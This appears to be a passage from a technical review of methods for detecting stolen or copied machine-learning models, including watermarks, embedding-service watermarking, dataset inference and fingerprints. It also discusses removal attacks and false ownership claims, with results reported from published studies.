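| CIFAR-10 | 12.0% | 88.0–94.0% | 74.7–79.3% |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 broad classes | 6.7% | 81.3–85.3% | 64.7–70.7% |
| Imagenette (ImageNet subset) | 11.4% | 83.3–86.7% | 73.3–76.7% |
| DBPedia (text topics) | 15.4% | 94.3–97.3% | 80.6–88.7% |
| Spoken commands | 8.7% | 94.0–95.0% | 79.4–82.1% |

Xiao and colleagues report a success rate of at least 70.15% after copying and a removal attack, although one of the ten copies fell to 64.7%, which is still far above the 6.7% for an unmarked model. The attack adds strong distortions to ordinary inputs, gives them random labels, and fine-tunes the model on them with a fresh last layer. It was much more effective against an earlier watermark called EWE, which had survived copying almost intact. When applied directly to a victim model with EWE, the attack cut the success rate from 99.9% to 3.8% and lowered accuracy by only half a point.

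In these experiments, the copies kept the victim's classes. A new head would remove the labels that the owner counts, but the features of the watermark examples might still cluster. In one test, the removal attack cut the share of these examples that got the original watermark label to 19.6%, yet their features stayed close together. A new head would probably put most of such a cluster in one class, whatever its classes mean. The owner could look for this, but would have to show that innocent models with the same new task don't also put all the watermark examples in one class.

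Jiang and colleagues designed their watermark to work with new heads. The owner trains the extractor so that a picture and the same picture with a secret pattern added get feature vectors at right angles to each other. An unmarked extractor gives the two pictures nearly the same vector. A new head on the marked extractor should therefore change its confidence sharply when the pattern appears, and the owner can check this without knowing what the classes mean. The method also spreads the marked pictures among ordinary ones in feature space, because a tight, isolated cluster can help a thief find and remove a watermark. Class-feature watermarks could have this weakness.

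The attacks Jiang and colleagues list for *ArmSSL* include fine-tuning and pruning, which deletes parts of a network, but not copying by query. A thief's ordinary queries wouldn't contain the secret pattern, so the results for hyperdimensional classifiers and small neural networks give reason to doubt that the watermark would carry over to a substitute. An owner could find watermarks that do carry over by simulating the theft. In *DeepTracer* (2025), the owner makes a simulated stolen copy and keeps only the watermark inputs that work on both the original model and the copy.

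### Marking the vectors of an embedding service

An embedding service can put the watermark directly into the vectors it returns. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, present a method called GeoMark:

1. The owner chooses the vector of one ordinary text as a secret target, w.
2. The owner picks five other vectors as anchors, each as far as possible from w and from the anchors already chosen.
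3. Around each anchor, the owner marks out a neighbourhood that contains the nearest 4% of texts.
4. If a customer's text falls in any neighbourhood, the service adds 0.4w to its vector and rescales the result to length 1. Other vectors stay as they are.
5. To check a suspect, the owner tests whether its vectors for texts from the neighbourhoods lie closer to its vector for the target text than its vectors for other texts do.

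If a text's vector is (1, 0) and w is (0, 1), the service returns (0.93, 0.37). The vector's cosine similarity to w rises from 0 to 0.37, but its similarity to the original is still 0.93. Most texts fell outside the neighbourhoods, so the average similarity between original and returned vectors was about 0.98.

The researchers trained a BERT-based substitute to copy an OpenAI embedding service. On all four text datasets, the test for the watermark gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, meaning a difference that large would almost never arise by chance. The p-value stayed below 0.002 when the thief paraphrased the texts or shifted or removed some of the numbers in the vectors. For substitutes trained on unmarked vectors, the average result was never significant, with p-values above 0.38. RegionMarker, an earlier method that the researchers reimplemented, wrongly found a watermark in unmarked substitutes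 on three of the four datasets.

GeoMark was not tested on predictions or after a change of task. It needs vectors both to plant the watermark and to find it, so the owner couldn't use the same check on a service that returns only labels from a new head.

### Dataset inference

Dataset inference uses the owner's private training data as evidence, so the owner doesn't have to modify the victim model. It relies on overfitting, which makes a network respond slightly differently to its training examples than to new ones. A copy may inherit this difference. The original method measured how far examples lie from a classifier's decision boundaries. A new head on a copied feature extractor has different boundaries, so that measurement wouldn't work in the same way.

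In *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to feature extractors:

1. An arbitrator splits some of the owner's training pictures into two groups and takes a third group of similar pictures that the victim never saw.
2. The arbitrator runs the first group through the suspect extractor and fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors, which describes their distribution as a sum of bell-shaped clouds.
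3. The arbitrator calculates how likely the vectors of the other two groups are under this distribution.
4. If the second training group is significantly more likely than the unseen group, with a p-value below 0.05, the arbitrator concludes that the extractor was stolen.

Dziedzic and colleagues also proposed two measures of how similar an extractor is to the victim. The first estimates their mutual information,

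I = H(victim) + H(suspect) − H(victim, suspect),

where H is the entropy of the feature vectors. They rescale it so that an untrained network scores 0 and the victim scores 1. The second is the average cosine similarity between the two extractors' vectors for the same picture. For a victim trained on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Extractor | p-value | Mutual information | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
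| Copy, CIFAR-10 queries | 0.0000009 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Copy, house-number queries | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Independent, trained on CIFAR-100 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.0007 |
| Independent, trained on house numbers | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.0001 |

The test was less reliable for copies made with few queries. For a victim trained on ImageNet and queried with ImageNet pictures, the p-value was 0.11 after 30,000 queries and 0.004 after 40,000. With pictures from STL-10, it was still 0.06 after 50,000.

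The thief in these experiments received feature vectors and trained the copy to match them, which is why cosine similarity separates copies from independent extractors so well. Cosine similarity would probably fail for a substitute trained on predictions, because its vectors would have their own coordinates. Shuffling the numbers in a copy's vectors reduced the cosine score from 0.50 to 0.002, while the mutual information score barely changed. But mutual information can be high without copying. With a victim trained on house numbers, independent extractors scored 0.90, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 for copies. CKA would also be robust to shuffling, but like mutual information, it needs a baseline from independent networks.

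Dziedzic and colleagues did not try their test on extractors that were copied from predictions or retrained for a new task. Adding a new head alone wouldn't keep their test from working, because the arbitrator has access to the suspect's extractor and can read its vectors before they reach the head. An owner who can only query the suspect's service doesn't have that access.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a pattern in the victim's existing behaviour that the owner looks for in a suspect. Many fingerprints consist of adversarial examples that make the victim and its copies give the same wrong label, so they fail when the classes change. Guan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition*, instead compare how each model's outputs for different pictures relate to one another:

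1. The owner takes some ordinary pictures and compresses them as JPEGs. Models trained for the same task usually agree on clean pictures, and compression brings out their differences.
2. The owner sends the n pictures to both models and calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs within each model.
3. The owner subtracts one model's n × n table of similarities from the other's and averages the absolute differences.
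4. If the average is below a threshold, the owner treats the suspect as a copy.

The two models can have different classes, as in this invented example with three photographs:

| Photograph | Victim (bird, vehicle) | Suspect (forest, field, city) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| B | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| C | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |

The similarities for the pairs AB, AC and BC are 0.94, 0.35 and 0.64 in the victim, and 0.98, 0.33 and 0.38 in the suspect. The average difference over all nine entries of the table is 0.07. Whether that is close depends on the distances to independently trained models.

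Guan and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen stolen model lies closer to the victim than a randomly chosen independent one. Random guessing scores 0.5. For a facial-expression classifier, the AUC was 0.92 for substitutes trained on hard labels and 0.97 for those trained on probabilities. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, it was 1.00 for both kinds of substitute. Guan and colleagues also adapted the method to services that return only whether two photographs show the same person. The owner compares each picture with 50 others of that person and uses the 50 yes-or-no answers as the picture's output vector.

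In a separate experiment, the thief had the victim's own network and retrained it for new classes. The AUC was again 1.00, both for a CIFAR-10 model moved to ten CIFAR-100 classes and for a Tiny-ImageNet model moved to 100 new classes. The method therefore detected substitutes trained only on the victim's predictions and stolen networks retrained for a new task, but Guan and colleagues never tested it on a substitute that was trained on predictions and then moved to a new task.

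Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, got much worse results when they tested sample correlation on classifiers of flowers and dog breeds. The method identified all 8 models made by extraction but none of the 12 moved to new tasks, and it wrongly flagged 39.6% of 144 comparisons with independent models. A badly chosen threshold can't explain this, because if every transferred model lies above the threshold and 39.6% of the independent comparisons lie below it, the AUC for transferred models can't exceed 0.60. The studies used different datasets and different independent models. Until someone explains the disagreement, the high AUC after a change of task is weak support for an accusation.

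### False accusations

Two models can look alike because their owners used similar data. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which dataset inference often flagged independently trained extractors as copies when their training data was similar to the victim's. Dziedzic and colleagues didn't test this case, because their independent extractors were trained on different datasets. Dataset inference also requires private training data, since a rival's model trained on the same public photographs might show the same overfitting without being a copy. Shared pretraining can also make independent models look alike, so the owner's comparison models should include some that started from the same public weights and were trained without querying the victim.

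An accuser may also cheat. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe how to accuse someone whose model doesn't exist yet:

1. The accuser trains a model on data like those a future rival will use.
2. The accuser alters pictures until the model gives chosen wrong labels, looking for alterations that would fool other models too.
3. The accuser registers the pictures and labels as a watermark or fingerprint, with a timestamp.
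4. When a rival releases an independent model, it makes many of the same mistakes, and the judge takes them as evidence of theft.

The timestamp doesn't expose the fraud, because the accuser did register the evidence first. A judge who bases the threshold on the highest match rate among independent models makes false claims easy, but basing it on the lowest rate among known copies lets a thief escape by slightly altering the stolen model. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 methods and attacked five well-known ones, including dataset inference. Their false claims succeeded against all five in realistic settings. The models they falsely claimed to own included the one behind Amazon's image recognition service, Rekognition.

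Shao and colleagues found that fingerprints based on similar outputs have the opposite weakness. A dishonest accuser can alter pictures to make them unusually easy, so that any competent model gives nearly the same confident answer. With one method, this reduced the average distance between a flower classifier and independent models from 0.114 to 0.083, below the average of 0.092 for real copies. For the dog classifiers, sample correlation barely separated copies from independent models even before the attack, with average distances of 0.079 and 0.080.

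Their reply, FIT-Print, requires the accuser to choose the fingerprint's message in advance. The owner registers a 16 × 16 pixel black-and-white logo, which gives 256 bits, and makes tiny changes to pictures until the victim's outputs reproduce it. In one version, each bit comes from a single picture. The bit is 1 if the model's outputs for the original and altered pictures have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, and −1 if not. The owner also optimises the pictures on modified versions of the victim, so that copies are more likely to reproduce the message.

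A suspect counts as a copy if it gets no more than 80 of the 256 bits wrong. Random bits would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. In the tests, copies got about 3% of the bits wrong on average and independent models about 57%. The method identified all 48 reused models, including the 8 made by extraction and the 12 moved to new tasks, and flagged none of the independent ones. Shao and colleagues also simulated a cheating accuser who optimised the pictures on independent models as well, but this hardly changed the error rates on other independent models.

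FIT-Print suits a copied extractor with a new head because it compares two outputs of the same model, so the suspect's classes don't have to match the victim's. But its tests again used separate groups for extracted models and models with new tasks. The standard version also needs the suspect's class scores, which the owner can't get from a service that returns only hard labels.
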